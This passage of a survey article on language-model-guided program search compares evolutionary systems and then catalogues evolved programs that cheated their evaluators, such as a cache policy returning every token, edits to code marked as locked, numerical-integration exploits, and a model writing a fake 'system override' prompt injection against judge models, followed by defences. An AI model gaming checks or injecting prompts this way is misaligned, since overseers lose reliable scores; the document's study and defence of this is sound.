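These results conflict with the ablations less than they seem to. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve did worse when the model saw only the starting program, and in Gideoni and colleagues' tests sequential sampling did better on average than random sampling, so showing the model earlier attempts appears to help. There is much less evidence that elaborate methods for choosing which attempts to show help, at least at budgets of tens of dollars. For larger budgets, Gideoni and colleagues cite a study of formal proofs by Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

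### Changing the problem

In the uncertainty inequality, every method in the table stopped at 0.3521, which was probably about the best value possible for a function built from the four components allowed. Gideoni and colleagues wrote a new formulation themselves, which allowed eight components and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods then reached 0.3482. AlphaEvolve's search had improved the old bound by 0.0002, and the new formulation improved it by a further 0.0039, nearly 20 times as much.

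In *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026), the model writes three functions instead of a complete optimiser. One creates a starting arrangement, one improves an arrangement and one shakes it up. Fixed code then uses them to run a standard routine called basin-hopping, which shakes the best arrangement, sometimes hard and sometimes gently, improves the result, and keeps it if it is no worse.

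They compared ImprovEvolve with GigaEvo, the open system they had built on, running each three times under the same conditions. When the task was to pack 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger one, the larger hexagon's average side length was 3.9309 with GigaEvo and 3.9261 with ImprovEvolve. On the second autocorrelation inequality, ImprovEvolve raised the average score from 0.9430 to 0.9494. They report p-values of 0.0086 and 0.0493, where a p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two systems were equally good. Those values fit one-sided tests, which count only differences in ImprovEvolve's favour. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.02 and 0.10, so the hexagon result is fairly solid, but the autocorrelation result could be luck.

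ImprovEvolve's headline record on the autocorrelation inequality, 0.96258, came from a program that a person had edited, and the search started from AlphaEvolve's solution, which already scored 0.96102. The main edit let the program describe the function with 1.6 million steps, where AlphaEvolve had used 50,000. With neither the starting point nor the edits, ImprovEvolve's best score was 0.9512.

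### Comparisons with ordinary optimisation

Methods that use no language model have beaten some of AlphaEvolve's records. Kravatskiy and colleagues list results by Berthold and colleagues, who wrote the hexagon problem as equations and inequalities and gave it to general-purpose solvers. For 11 hexagons, the solvers reached a side of 3.9249, compared with AlphaEvolve's 3.9301 and ImprovEvolve's best of 3.9245. For 12 hexagons, they reached 3.9417, compared with AlphaEvolve's 3.9419. A new record on a problem like this may mean only that nobody had tried a good solver on it.

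*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes a system with no program database and no islands. In each round, one call to Claude Fable 5.1 produces a complete new program for packing circles of different sizes into a square, and the system keeps it only if it beats the current one. The model calls cost $27.72, and Packomania, a website that lists the best known packings, accepted ten new records from the system, for between 101 and 114 circles.

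But Sander's own results table shows that the seed program had beaten all ten records before the first model call. The ten totals rose by 2.59 over the old records, and the model's rewrites can account for at most 0.59 of that. The old records were also weak. Adding a tiny circle to a packing of 101 always gives a packing of 102 with a larger total, yet the old records for 102, 103, 105 and 106 circles were all lower than the one for 101.

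The rewrites did improve the program, mostly early on. The first $4.96 of spending raised the total over the test cases by 0.57, and the remaining $22.76 raised it by about 0.02. On 26 and 32 circles, which other people had worked on much harder, the system equalled the records or came within a millionth of them but did not beat either, a respectable result for such a simple loop. The ten records, however, are evidence that a decent conventional solver can do well on neglected cases.

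*RadonBench* (Xu, De Loera and colleagues, 2026) gave five search methods an open problem in geometry. They had to find a set of points with whole-number coordinates that can't be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the smallest convex shapes containing them) share a whole-number point. The corners of a 1×1 square qualify because the diagonals cross at (½, ½), but those of a 2×2 square don't, because the diagonals cross at (1, 1). Mathematicians already know such sets with 10 points in three dimensions and 20 in four, so the methods looked for sets with 11 and 21.

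All five methods failed. Two came within one shared point of success in both three and four dimensions. One was an AlphaEvolve-style search using OpenEvolve, which took 7 rewrites in three dimensions and 11 in four. The other was a greedy search that just moves one point at a time by one unit. It got that close from 27 of its 1,000 starts in three dimensions and 25 of 1,000 in four. An exhaustive search for the last point and a system modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero both stopped at two shared points.

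Xu and colleagues didn't give the methods equal computing or equal numbers of evaluator calls, and they decline to rank them by efficiency. The OpenEvolve search was very short, with one run of 20 rewrites in each dimension. There may also be no larger set to find. The tie with a greedy search is a good reason not to assume that a language model helps, but it isn't evidence against a benefit.

### Luck and the price of a discovery

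Success rates vary widely between problems. FunSearch beat the standard bin-packing rules in all ten of its runs, found a full-size admissible set with n = 12 in three of five, and found the 512-point cap set in only 4 of 140. At that last rate, someone who tried FunSearch three times would have a 92% chance of failing every time and might conclude that the method doesn't work. Comparing two systems with three runs each would be close to useless on such a problem.

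The cost of a discovery is therefore the price of a run divided by the share of runs that succeed. A FunSearch run cost an estimated $800 to $1,400, and two runs in five found the admissible set with n = 15, so that discovery cost roughly $2,000 to $3,500. If the cap set runs were about as expensive, the 512-point set cost $28,000 to $49,000. These figures are rough because the price per run is an estimate for StarCoder, while the successful runs used Codey. They also exclude the researchers' time and any problems that led nowhere.

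The results also depend on the prompt. ShinkaEvolve reached its best 26-circle packing in three out of three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, and in one out of three with Gideoni and colleagues' plain prompt. The same hints made both baselines worse. Running each system with the prompt that works best for it would therefore compare the prompts as much as the systems.

In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) try to lower the cost by asking the model for several different programs in one reply. If the prompt costs 4 cents and each program 1 cent, five separate calls cost 25 cents, while one call for five programs costs 9. The number of programs per call starts at five. It rises by two after three calls in a row add nothing to an island's archive, and falls by two after three in a row each add something. The study covers eight tasks and two Gemini models,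 with five runs for each combination, and the rival systems could spend as much on model calls as TurboEvolve did on average. Yang and colleagues report better results for the money and less variation between runs.

Systems that spend the same amount on the model can still spend different amounts on evaluation. A system that gets more programs for its money also has more to run, and if each takes five minutes to score, the evaluator may cost more than the model. Yang and colleagues therefore ran separate comparisons with equal evaluator computing. Comparing systems by the number of programs submitted can also mislead, because AgenticEvolve's agents could run up to ten experiments for each submission, and the count could miss most of what they tried.

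A fair comparison has to fix the model, the prompt and the formulation, and report results at equal model cost and equal evaluator compute. It needs enough runs to estimate the success rate, which may mean dozens. It should also give the seed program's own score, as Sander does, to show how much of the result was there before the search began. Gideoni and colleagues come closest to meeting the first requirements but use too few runs. Kravatskiy and colleagues and Yang and colleagues did better on repeated runs, but they tested their systems mainly against other evolutionary ones, so their results are weak evidence on whether evolution is needed.

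### Whether the model already knew the answer

Many of the constructions that AlphaEvolve matched were in published papers, which may have been in the model's training data. These matches could be partly recall, and nobody has shown how many were.

Memorization is less of a concern for new records, because a model can't copy an answer that didn't exist. Gideoni and colleagues used models whose training data ended in January 2025, four months before AlphaEvolve's results came out. Sequential sampling beat the pre-AlphaEvolve records on four of the nine problems. Memory of a published answer can't explain those four, but the model could still have started from something it remembered. The 48-multiplication method is less clear-cut because Kaporin's came first, although AlphaEvolve's isn't a rewritten version of it.

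A model also can't necessarily reproduce a construction that appears in its training data. A 2022 paper, published well before the January 2025 cut-off, describes how to place 592 balls around a central one in 11 dimensions, yet both baselines reached only 438. Kravatskiy and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the source text of that paper and still needed about 20 exchanges to get working code. Some intermediate versions produced fewer than 100 valid balls, and an evolutionary search would probably have discarded them long before the idea worked.

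Newer models are more likely to recall a known solution instead of finding one, because AlphaEvolve's constructions and the programs that produced many later records are public. Sander's near-match on 26 circles came from a 2026 model, which may well have seen earlier solutions. If researchers keep using the same famous problems, they will find it harder to tell whether a result came from search or memory. They can avoid this by using problem sizes that nobody has published, such as the packings of 25 to 30 hexagons that Kravatskiy and colleagues tried, but then they have no earlier record to compare with.

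### How much each explanation accounts for

The answer depends heavily on the type of problem:

| Type of problem | Evolution | Model | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small numerical objects, such as 26 circles | adds little to repeated sampling | often enough by itself | sets the limit on the score |
| Large patterned objects, such as admissible sets | clearly helped FunSearch | necessary, but a modest one worked | the skeleton was crucial |
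| Large numerical searches, such as matrix multiplication | probably important | a stronger one probably helps | background in the prompt helps |
| Contest programs and data science | choosing good parents adds little | not tested separately | error messages matter in data science |

The strongest evidence is for the set-up, because it comes from several independent teams and includes the largest single effect, from reformulating the uncertainty inequality. Random edits did much worse than the model's, which is good evidence that the model contributes, but most studies give every method the same models, so they can't measure how much a better model adds.

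Evolution has the most uneven record. The best evidence for it comes from large problems, where only the developers have run the tests. An outside team could learn a lot by trying sequential sampling on the matrix multiplication problem with AlphaEvolve's prompts and budget. If sequential sampling also got down to 48 multiplications, the useful part of evolution would be showing the model its earlier attempts, and carefully selecting parents would be mostly unnecessary.

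## Recorded cases of programs that cheated their evaluator

Several research teams have caught evolved programs that scored well without doing their task. The teams usually noticed because the score was implausibly good. Few studies describe such cases in detail, and the only useful count of how often they happen comes from one small experiment.

### A cache policy that kept everything

While a language model reads a long prompt, it stores numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) to refer back to later. This store, the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy determines which tokens to drop from the cache. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for better policies.

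In these runs, a policy had to rate every token and return the positions of the k best, where k was the number the smaller cache could hold. The evaluator measured how well a language model answered questions using only the tokens the policy had kept. It didn't check how many positions the policy returned. The exploit came from a change to one line:

```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]   # the k best positions
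return np.argpartition(scores, -k)        # every position
```

Suppose five tokens have ratings of 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, and the cache can hold two. `argpartition` moves the positions of the two highest-rated tokens to the end of the list, giving an order such as 2, 0, 4, 3, 1 (counting from 0). The ending `[-k:]` then keeps only 3 and 1. In two of four runs, the model dropped those five characters, so the policy returned every position and the cache stayed at full size.

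Both policies scored 95.6 on RULER, a set of 13 tests that mostly ask a model to find or track facts in a long text. The same model scored 95.7 with its full cache. A policy that really discarded 88% of the cache should have done much worse, so the researchers checked which tokens the two policies had kept. After the researchers restored the missing characters, the policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. Existing methods scored between 42.2 and 70.6 on the same test, so the first policy was within their range and the second was worse than all of them.

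### The same exploit in locked code

Poudel and colleagues later wrote a new seed program in which the model was meant to change only the formula that rates the tokens. Comments marked the rest of the code, including the line that selects the best k, as off limits.

At iteration 1,073 of 1,500, the search found a policy that scored 90.70 while discarding 83% of the cache. At iteration 1,264, another program scored 95.61 by deleting the same five characters, this time from code that was meant to be locked.

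OpenEvolve didn't enforce the comments. Its standard prompt didn't tell the model that any code was off limits, and it accepted edits outside the marked block. Earlier in the run, another edit had cut a protected list of 22 data fields to five.

The search treated the false record as its best program and didn't keep the good policy from iteration 1,073. The researchers threw out the false record and reported the earlier policy. This is clearer evidence of harm than the circle-packing experiment by Ishibashi and colleagues, in which removing exploits made little difference to the best valid score. But it comes from a single run, because the team's other two runs had stalled.

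### Gaps between the test points

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve concerned how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. For a non-negative function f, the score was the smallest value of

`∫ f(x) f(x+t) dx / (∫ f(x) dx)²`

over all shifts t from 0 to 1. Mathematicians had already proved that this can't exceed 0.411. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically and accepted any function AlphaEvolve proposed. AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions that exploited the numerical method and got impossibly high scores.

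A row of narrow spikes shows how a function could do this. Put 21 spikes of height 1 and width 0.01 at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2, and suppose the evaluator tests only shifts that are multiples of 0.1. Each of these shifts lines up at least 11 pairs of spikes, so the evaluator would return

`(11 × 0.01) / (21 × 0.01)² ≈ 2.5`

That is about six times the proven limit. At a shift of 0.05, no spikes overlap at all, so the true score is 0.

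The team didn't repair this evaluator. They say that if they tried again, they would allow only step functions of limited height and fixed step width, which had worked on similar problems.

In another problem, the evaluator had an error in its geometry. The aim was to find the smallest share of triangles (three nodes that are all connected) that a large network can have for each share of connections. AlphaEvolve had to return 100 networks, which the evaluator plotted with the share of connections on the horizontal axis and the share of triangles on the vertical axis. The evaluator then joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, scoring smaller areas as better. It didn't check whether networks could exist along those lines.

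Often no network could have the values on the straight lines between AlphaEvolve's points. A network with half of all possible connections can avoid triangles completely, while one with two thirds of them must contain at least 22.2% of all possible triangles. Halfway between the two, the straight line gives 11.1%, but the true minimum is 11.9%. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of this impossible region as they could.

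The researchers saw the mistake when AlphaEvolve's area came out smaller than the area under the true curve, which another mathematician had already worked out. They replaced the straight lines with bounds that hold for every network, and the search then converged to the correct curve.

### Cheap language models as judges

Georgiev and colleagues also ran two experiments in which the evolved program could question a language model. In the first, the program had to identify hidden mathematical functions, and it earned 1,000 units for each correct answer. It could pay 1 unit to see a function's value at one point, or 10 units to ask a simple question of a model that knew the function but had instructions never to reveal it. Scoring a single program took hundreds of model calls, so the team could afford only very cheap models.

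Some programs found ways to phrase their questions that made the model reveal the function. Asked whether a function was periodic, for example, the model might begin its answer by writing out the formula, 1/(x+6). The best programs got it to do this as quickly as possible. The researchers then accepted only "yes" or "no" and treated any other reply as "yes". After this change, the programs still did better than ones that couldn't ask questions, but they were less reliable than the team had hoped, partly because the cheap model often gave wrong answers.

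The second experiment was a logic puzzle with three doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One of three guards always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only when the question is about the prize behind Door A. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before it opened a door. Choosing at random wins $70 on average. The evaluator tested each program on all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes, with cheap language models playing the guards, and averaged the winnings.

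AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that would always win $110 if the guards followed their rules. It scored only $83 because the cheap models couldn't reliably answer its convoluted questions. Simpler wording raised the average to $94. In its notes, the model then proposed a prompt injection, which is text written to override another model's instructions. AlphaEvolve scored $103 with a question that included a claim of a system error and an instruction to the guard to answer truthfully. It got the full $110 with a longer message about a fake system override.

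The researchers could follow this change of approach in the model's code comments, and they do not report fixing the evaluator. It undervalued a correct strategy by $27 and gave full marks to one that real liars would have defeated. If the guards had understood the honest question, the search would have had nothing to gain from the override.

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI, the company that later built ShinkaEvolve, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. It used language models and evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on Nvidia's chips. Sakana claimed these kernels could run common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, a standard software library. The evaluator had to check that each kernel produced the right output and measure how long it took to run.

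Outside readers tested the published kernels and found some of the results were false. Sakana said in a correction to its announcement that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it avoid the correctness check. A kernel can easily be fast if it doesn't have to produce the right answer. The company said it had closed many of the loopholes and was revising its paper and results.

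The other teams caught their exploits before they published, whereas Sakana had already announced its speed-ups to the public.

### Five causes

The cases fall into five groups, although some could go in more than one:

| Cause | Case | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | Cache policies that returned every position | Score almost equal to that of the full cache |
| Missing condition | Triangle counts joined by straight lines | Score better than the known optimum |
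| Numerical tolerance | Irregular functions and numerical integration | Impossibly high score |
| Test set that can be memorised | Grid programs that print a finished grid | The program's code |
| Access to the scoring code | Edit to the cache policy's locked code | Score almost equal to that of the full cache |
| Access to the scoring code | Memory exploit in Sakana's evaluation code | Outside tests |
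| Judge that can be persuaded | Hidden functions and the three guards | Model replies and comments in the code |

The grid programs came from Bhan and colleagues, who used OpenEvolve to search for algorithms that build a grid. Something similar happened when Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to spread points as far apart as possible on a sphere. Many of the programs treated certain small numbers of points as special cases and used a general method only for the rest. This did no harm because the team mainly wanted good arrangements, but the same programs would have failed if the team had wanted one rule for every number of points.

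The locked cache code is also a borderline case. The program changed code that the researchers had tried to protect, but it gained from the change only because nothing checked the length of the output.

### How often it happens

The only useful count of cheating programs comes from the circle-packing experiment by Ishibashi and colleagues. Coding agents wrote the programs, and a second model reviewed each one for exploits. Like AgenticEvolve's agents, these agents could edit and run code before submitting it.

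The reviewer flagged 7.8% of the programs OpenAI's gpt-5.2-codex wrote in one setting and 16.6% in another, where the agents could also search a database of earlier attempts. Each figure is an average of only two runs, so the difference may be chance. The system didn't use flagged programs as parents, so repeated copying from flagged parents can't explain the high rates.

Even the lower rate is far above the 1 in 10,000 used earlier as an illustration. It may not apply to systems like AlphaEvolve, because the agents here had free access to the files in their workspace, including the evaluation code. The reviewer was a weaker model, gpt-5.1-codex-mini, and may have flagged some legitimate programs. But the runs without a reviewer produced impossible scores, so at least some of the exploits were real.

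The other studies don't count individual programs, but they suggest that a long search will often find a flaw if the evaluator has one. An exploit became the best program in two of the four short cache runs and in the long one, and AlphaEvolve found an exploit every time it worked on the overlap problem. How often evaluators have such flaws is unknown.

### Whether stronger models do it more

The reviewer flagged none of the programs written by gpt-5.1-codex-mini, the weaker model in the circle-packing experiment. That model wrote fewer programs, about 376 across the four reviewed runs, but a 7.8% rate would still have meant about 29 exploits. The reviewer was the same model, so it might have missed its own exploits. But in the runs without a reviewer, the weaker model's best scores were 2.63598 and 2.63586, both plausible, so it probably found no large exploit there either.

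This is reasonable evidence that the stronger model cheated more on this task, though the two models may differ in more than strength.

Poudel and colleagues recommend models with strong reasoning because they expect these to be more likely to respect limits that the software doesn't enforce, although they haven't tested this. Their long run used a Qwen3.5 model with about 32 billion parameters and no reasoning step, so an exploit doesn't require an especially capable model.

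Both teams could be right, because an exploit can start by accident or deliberately. A model can easily drop five characters by mistake, and selection will keep the result if it raises the score. A stronger model should make fewer such mistakes, but it is also better at finding a loophole and using it deliberately, as AlphaEvolve's model did with the guards.

During a test, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked. They could act on outside systems over many steps. In program search, by contrast, the model usually just proposes code, and selection can favour an exploit that the model produced by accident.

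### The cases nobody notices

Most of the recorded exploits were noticed because their scores were absurd. A cheat that raised a score by 1% would look like an ordinary improvement. If the cache policies had kept a few per cent more tokens than they should have, instead of all of them, their scores might well have passed as progress.

Small cheats matter because many records are set by tiny margins. Suppose an evaluator for the 26-circle problem lets circles overlap by 0.00001 to allow for rounding. A program could then add half of that to every radius and raise the sum of the radii by 0.00013, which is more than the 0.00012 gap between AlphaEvolve's result and ShinkaEvolve's.

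Exploits are also easier to notice when people already know the answer. People noticed the triangle error because they knew the true curve. On an open problem, the same score could have looked like a new record. Outsiders found Sakana's exploit because they could run the kernels, which they can't do with code that a company keeps private.

The published record could also exaggerate the problem, because researchers have more reason to write about a program that invents a system override than about a run in which nothing went wrong. Even Georgiev and colleagues, who reported their failures as well as their successes, don't say how many of the 67 problems produced an exploit. If a study doesn't mention cheating, that is only weak evidence that none occurred, unless someone has independently checked the final program.

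## How evaluators are made hard to cheat

No single check makes an evaluator safe, so careful teams combine several. Stronger checks usually cost more computing or preparation, or rule out some good programs along with the bad ones. From strongest to weakest, the main defences are:

| Defence | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The program meets its specification on every input | Whether the specification is right |
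| Exact or interval arithmetic | Rounding can't create a gain | Conditions missing from the check |
| Limits on what the search can change | Every candidate has the properties that the fixed code enforces | All other properties |
| Random comparison with a reference program | Frequent errors almost always show up | Rare errors |
| Fixed wrapper and separate scoring process | The program can't change its own score | Flaws in the scoring rule |
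| Held-out tests | Purely memorised answers fail | Shortcuts that also pass the hidden tests |
| Second model that reads the code | Nothing, though it catches many obvious exploits | Subtle exploits |
| Human review | Nothing, though people can notice that the goal is wrong | Whatever the reviewer misses |

### Formal proof

To use a proof assistant such as Lean as an evaluator, people first write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. The search must then produce a program and a proof that the program meets the specification on every possible input, whereas ordinary tests cover only the inputs somebody tried.

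Requiring a proof that each program meets its specification takes a lot of preparation, because someone has to define every concept in the specification. It also makes the search harder, since a correct program counts as a failure if nobody can find its proof.

An agent that can edit its own files may also cheat on the proof. It could weaken the theorem, redefine one of its terms or add an axiom that makes the theorem trivial. The final check therefore has to use a copy of the specification that the agent can't change.

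### Quantum programs too large to run

Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, used Lean to check programs that no existing computer can test. Some of these programs need thousands of error-corrected qubits, the units of a quantum computer's memory. Today's quantum processors are far too small, and ordinary computers generally can't simulate that many qubits because each extra one doubles the amount of information to track.

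The researchers, from Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI, began each task with a Lean file that specified what the program had to do and how to count its cost. The file had gaps for the program, its cost and the proofs, and teams of Gemini 4 agents filled them in. Each researcher set up a team and told it to lower the cost without suggesting how. The teams ranged from a single agent to a hierarchy of specialists.

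The proofs work backwards through a program. If x must be 4 after the step "add 1 to x", it must be 3 before that step, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step. Where a circuit can branch, the resource count uses the branch that needs more resources.

An outside verifier rebuilt every submission in a clean environment. It accepted a program only if three conditions held:

1. The theorems and all the definitions behind them matched the frozen specification.
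2. The proofs had no gaps and used only Lean's three standard axioms.
3. The proved cost equalled the claimed cost.

Some candidates had bypassed the Lean checks in the agents' own workspace, and the verifier and criticism from other teams filtered them out.

The teams shared a wiki that contained the best verified program for each problem, reusable pieces of proof and notes on dead ends. A new program normally had to cut the cost by at least 5% to replace the old one. Every four hours, agents from different teams met in an online forum to criticise each other's proposals. A proposal counted as a result only after someone had proved it.

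For four of the five problems, the cost was the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, a kind of operation that is expensive on error-corrected machines:

| Problem | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine function | more than 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | more than 290 times |
| Energy loss of particles in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
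| Motion of a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22 times |
| Energy levels of a drug-processing enzyme | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49 times |

The fifth problem was a parallel version of Grover's algorithm, which searches an unsorted list. The goal was to minimize the expected number of rounds of queries. The agents' programs reduced this number by a factor of up to 2.57 for finding all the marked items and up to 1.22 for finding any one of them. When the list had only one marked item, they only matched the best earlier method.

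In the fusion problem, most of the gain came from representing the electrons on a grid in ordinary space. At most two electrons can share a grid point, and the program uses this rule to avoid unnecessary computation for impossible arrangements. The new circuit needs 12.8 times fewer steps, though each step takes 1.42 times as many T gates, and it uses 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650.

The arcsine improvement is the largest, but formal proof contributed least to it. The agents first used a restricted set of gates that ordinary computers can test quickly, which brought the cost down to 498,168, about 217 times below the baseline. Working in Lean, they reached 415,200 with circuits that could still be tested this way, and only the final 11% cut, to 369,800, needed circuits that could not. The baseline dates from 2018, and Shirobokov and colleagues note that a newer square-root circuit could lower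 its cost by up to a factor of three, which would reduce the improvement to roughly 97 times. On the other hand, the baseline was less accurate than the new circuit, and they left some of the baseline's parts out of the count.

The three scientific simulations are better evidence for formal proof, since nobody could have tested those circuits by running them. For the enzyme simulation, the researchers first updated the published resource estimate with later improvements, which roughly halved it, and then compared their circuit with the lower figure. These results do not make the simulations practical soon, because the new fusion circuit still needs about 10¹¹ T gates per run, while the researchers cite a projection of about a million operations for early error-corrected machines.

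Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo* (2026) notes that the team demonstrated nothing on quantum hardware. According to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026), the figures come from Google, and its announcement mentions no independent evaluation. The specifications and solutions are public, so anyone can rerun the proofs, but only an expert can judge whether the specifications and baselines are fair.

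The project broadly resembles evolutionary search. Agents propose programs, an automatic check accepts or rejects them, and new attempts can start from the best one so far. The wiki works like a program database, and the teams are a little like islands. For the light-sensitive molecule, the record changed teams eight times after the first team's initial run, and the final circuit combined techniques from three teams. Across the three simulations, the researchers traced an average of 61% of the cost reduction to ideas from within a team, 24% to the conferences and 15% to the wiki.

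But the agents decided what to try, ran their own experiments and read notes on earlier failures. No algorithm chose parents or assembled prompts, and the wiki kept the single best program for each problem instead of a varied archive. This setup is closer to AgenticEvolve, which has a persistent agent on each island, than to FunSearch. The savings are good evidence that searching against a strict evaluator works, but they are little evidence about whether evolution helps.

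### Exact and interval arithmetic

A computer can check many mathematical results without a proof assistant by testing the finished object with whole numbers or fractions. This exact arithmetic is slower than ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds, and some quantities can't be written exactly this way. For those, interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up so that the true value stays between them. A conservative evaluator then scores the program by the less favourable limit.

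Evaluator error matters most when the gain is tiny. AlphaEvolve lowered the bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem from 0.380926 to 0.380924, so an evaluator error of more than about 0.000002 could have produced the whole improvement.

The problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of n so that, when you subtract every number in one group from every number in the other, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. The smallest possible count for the most common difference, divided by n, approaches a constant as n grows.

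To bound the constant, mathematicians choose a function f between −1 and 1 whose values lie between 0 and 1 and whose area is 1. They set g = 1 − f on the same range, and both functions are 0 outside it. The score is the largest value, over all shifts x, of

`O(x) = ∫ f(t) g(t + x) dt`

Every valid f gives an upper bound on the constant, so lower scores are better.

A small example has four steps of width 0.5, with heights 0.2764, 0.7236, 0.7236 and 0.2764:

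```
O(0)   = 0.5 × 4 × 0.2764 × 0.7236                    = 0.40000608
O(0.5) = 0.5 × (0.2764² + 0.2764 × 0.7236 + 0.7236²)  = 0.39999848
O(1)   = 0.5 × (0.2764² + 0.7236²)                    = 0.29999696
O(1.5) = 0.5 × 0.2764 × 0.7236                        = 0.10000152
```

Negative shifts give the same values because f is symmetric. Between neighbouring shifts in this list, the overlap changes linearly, so it can't exceed the larger of the values at the two ends. The largest overlap at any shift is therefore one of these four values, and the true score is 0.40000608.

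An evaluator that rounded to four decimal places would return 0.4000, which is too low by 0.000006, three times AlphaEvolve's gain. The error would be much larger if the evaluator tested only whole-number shifts. With heights of about 0.2113 and 0.7887, it would return 0.3333, although the overlap at a shift of 0.5 is 0.4167. People would notice that error, because Ethan White proved in 2022 that no function can score below about 0.379. They might not notice if the test points were closer together and the score was too low by only 0.000002.

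A conservative evaluator can avoid both errors:

1. It accepts only a list of N whole numbers m(i) from 0 to D, and takes m(i)/D as the height of each step.
2. It checks that the numbers add up to exactly N × D/2, which makes the area 1.
3. For every shift of k steps, it adds up m(i) × (D − m(i+k)) over the steps that overlap, using whole numbers only.
4. It takes the largest total, S, and returns the fraction 2S/(N × D²), rounding up if it has to print a decimal.

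In the four-step example, D is 10,000 and S is 80,001,216, so the fraction is exactly 0.40000608. If this evaluator returned a score below the old bound, the improvement could not come from rounding or untested shifts.

Interval arithmetic would also settle the question if the interval were narrow enough. If the evaluator's error were at most 0.000001, the value for AlphaEvolve's function would lie between 0.380923 and 0.380925, and even the worse limit beats 0.380926. With an error bound of 0.000005, the worse limit would be 0.380929 and the evaluator would not count a gain.

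The exact check takes only about a million multiplications for a function with 1,000 steps. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic would also be accurate enough, with errors below a trillionth. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the worst-case error for a sum of 1,000 terms is about 0.00002, ten times the gain.

### Limits on what the search can change

FunSearch's cap set skeleton, which can't return an invalid set, shows how a search can make some kinds of cheating impossible. The same idea works for code that has to be fast. If a search can choose only the block size that a fixed routine uses to multiply matrices, every choice gives the same product apart from rounding, and a bad choice only makes the routine slower.

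The limits may exclude the best solution. In the arcsine work, the best circuit with the restricted gates cost 12% more than the best one without the restriction. The software also has to enforce the limits, because in the cache experiment the model edited code that a comment had marked as off limits.

### Comparison with a reference program

When the goal is a faster version of an existing program, the evaluator can run both on random inputs and compare the outputs. If the new program is wrong on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests all miss the error is

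`(1 − p)ⁿ`

A set of 3,000 tests has about a 5% chance of missing an error that affects one input in 1,000, and would almost certainly miss one that affects one in a million. The tests also need fresh inputs that the program can't predict, and the reference program may be slow to run.

Some problems allow a much stronger random check. Suppose a program returns C as the product of matrices A and B. The evaluator picks a random vector r of 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr. In exact arithmetic, each vector exposes a wrong C with probability at least one half, even if only one entry is wrong. After 20 vectors, the chance of missing the error is below one in a million, and the evaluator never multiplies two matrices. It must choose the vectors after it receives C, or the program could tailor a wrong answer to them.

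### A fixed wrapper and a separate scorer

A program that shares files or memory with its scorer may be able to change its own score. To prevent this, the evaluator can run the program in a restricted environment, accept only its output, and compute the score in a separate process.

Xu and colleagues built this kind of wrapper for their search for a point set that can't be split into two groups whose convex hulls share a point with whole-number coordinates. The model could change only four functions. Its program could call the checker up to 1,000 times and return up to 32 point sets. The evaluator then cut off access to the checker and redid every check itself, including whether the coordinates were whole numbers and the points were distinct.

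They also scored each point set separately and used the highest score as the program's score. Suppose one set had the required 11 points but five shared points, and another had no shared points but only 10 points. An evaluator that combined the first set's size with the second set's lack of shared points would report a complete solution that didn't exist.

A wrapper takes some engineering and repeats some computation, and it doesn't fix a flawed scoring rule. The cache policies that kept every token would have scored just as well in a perfectly isolated process, because their ordinary output exploited the scoring rule.

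### Held-out tests

A program that has memorised the visible test cases should fail on hidden ones. Hidden tests take little compute to run, but each case held back is one fewer for the search to use.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared hidden tests with two other ways to catch cheating. The researchers gave 154 hard programming-contest problems to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, all running 2025 models. The agents could read and edit both the visible tests and the script that ran them. The researchers hid 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten.

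Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test. Seven were cheats, mostly programs with hard-coded answers. Three used shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Treating every failure as cheating would have been wrong half the time, although a search should usually reject the other seven too.

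The more serious failures were three Claude Code programs that passed every visible and hidden test without solving the general problem. The tests for that problem were poorly spread, so hiding some of them didn't help.

The researchers also checked for changes to the test files. This is easy to automate, but they found no undeserved passes this way. Gemini CLI deleted the testing script several times, apparently to tidy up after its solution had passed, and in one run it edited the script even though its solution was correct. In a longer search, using a locked copy of the test files would be simpler and safer than checking for edits.

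### A second model that reads the code

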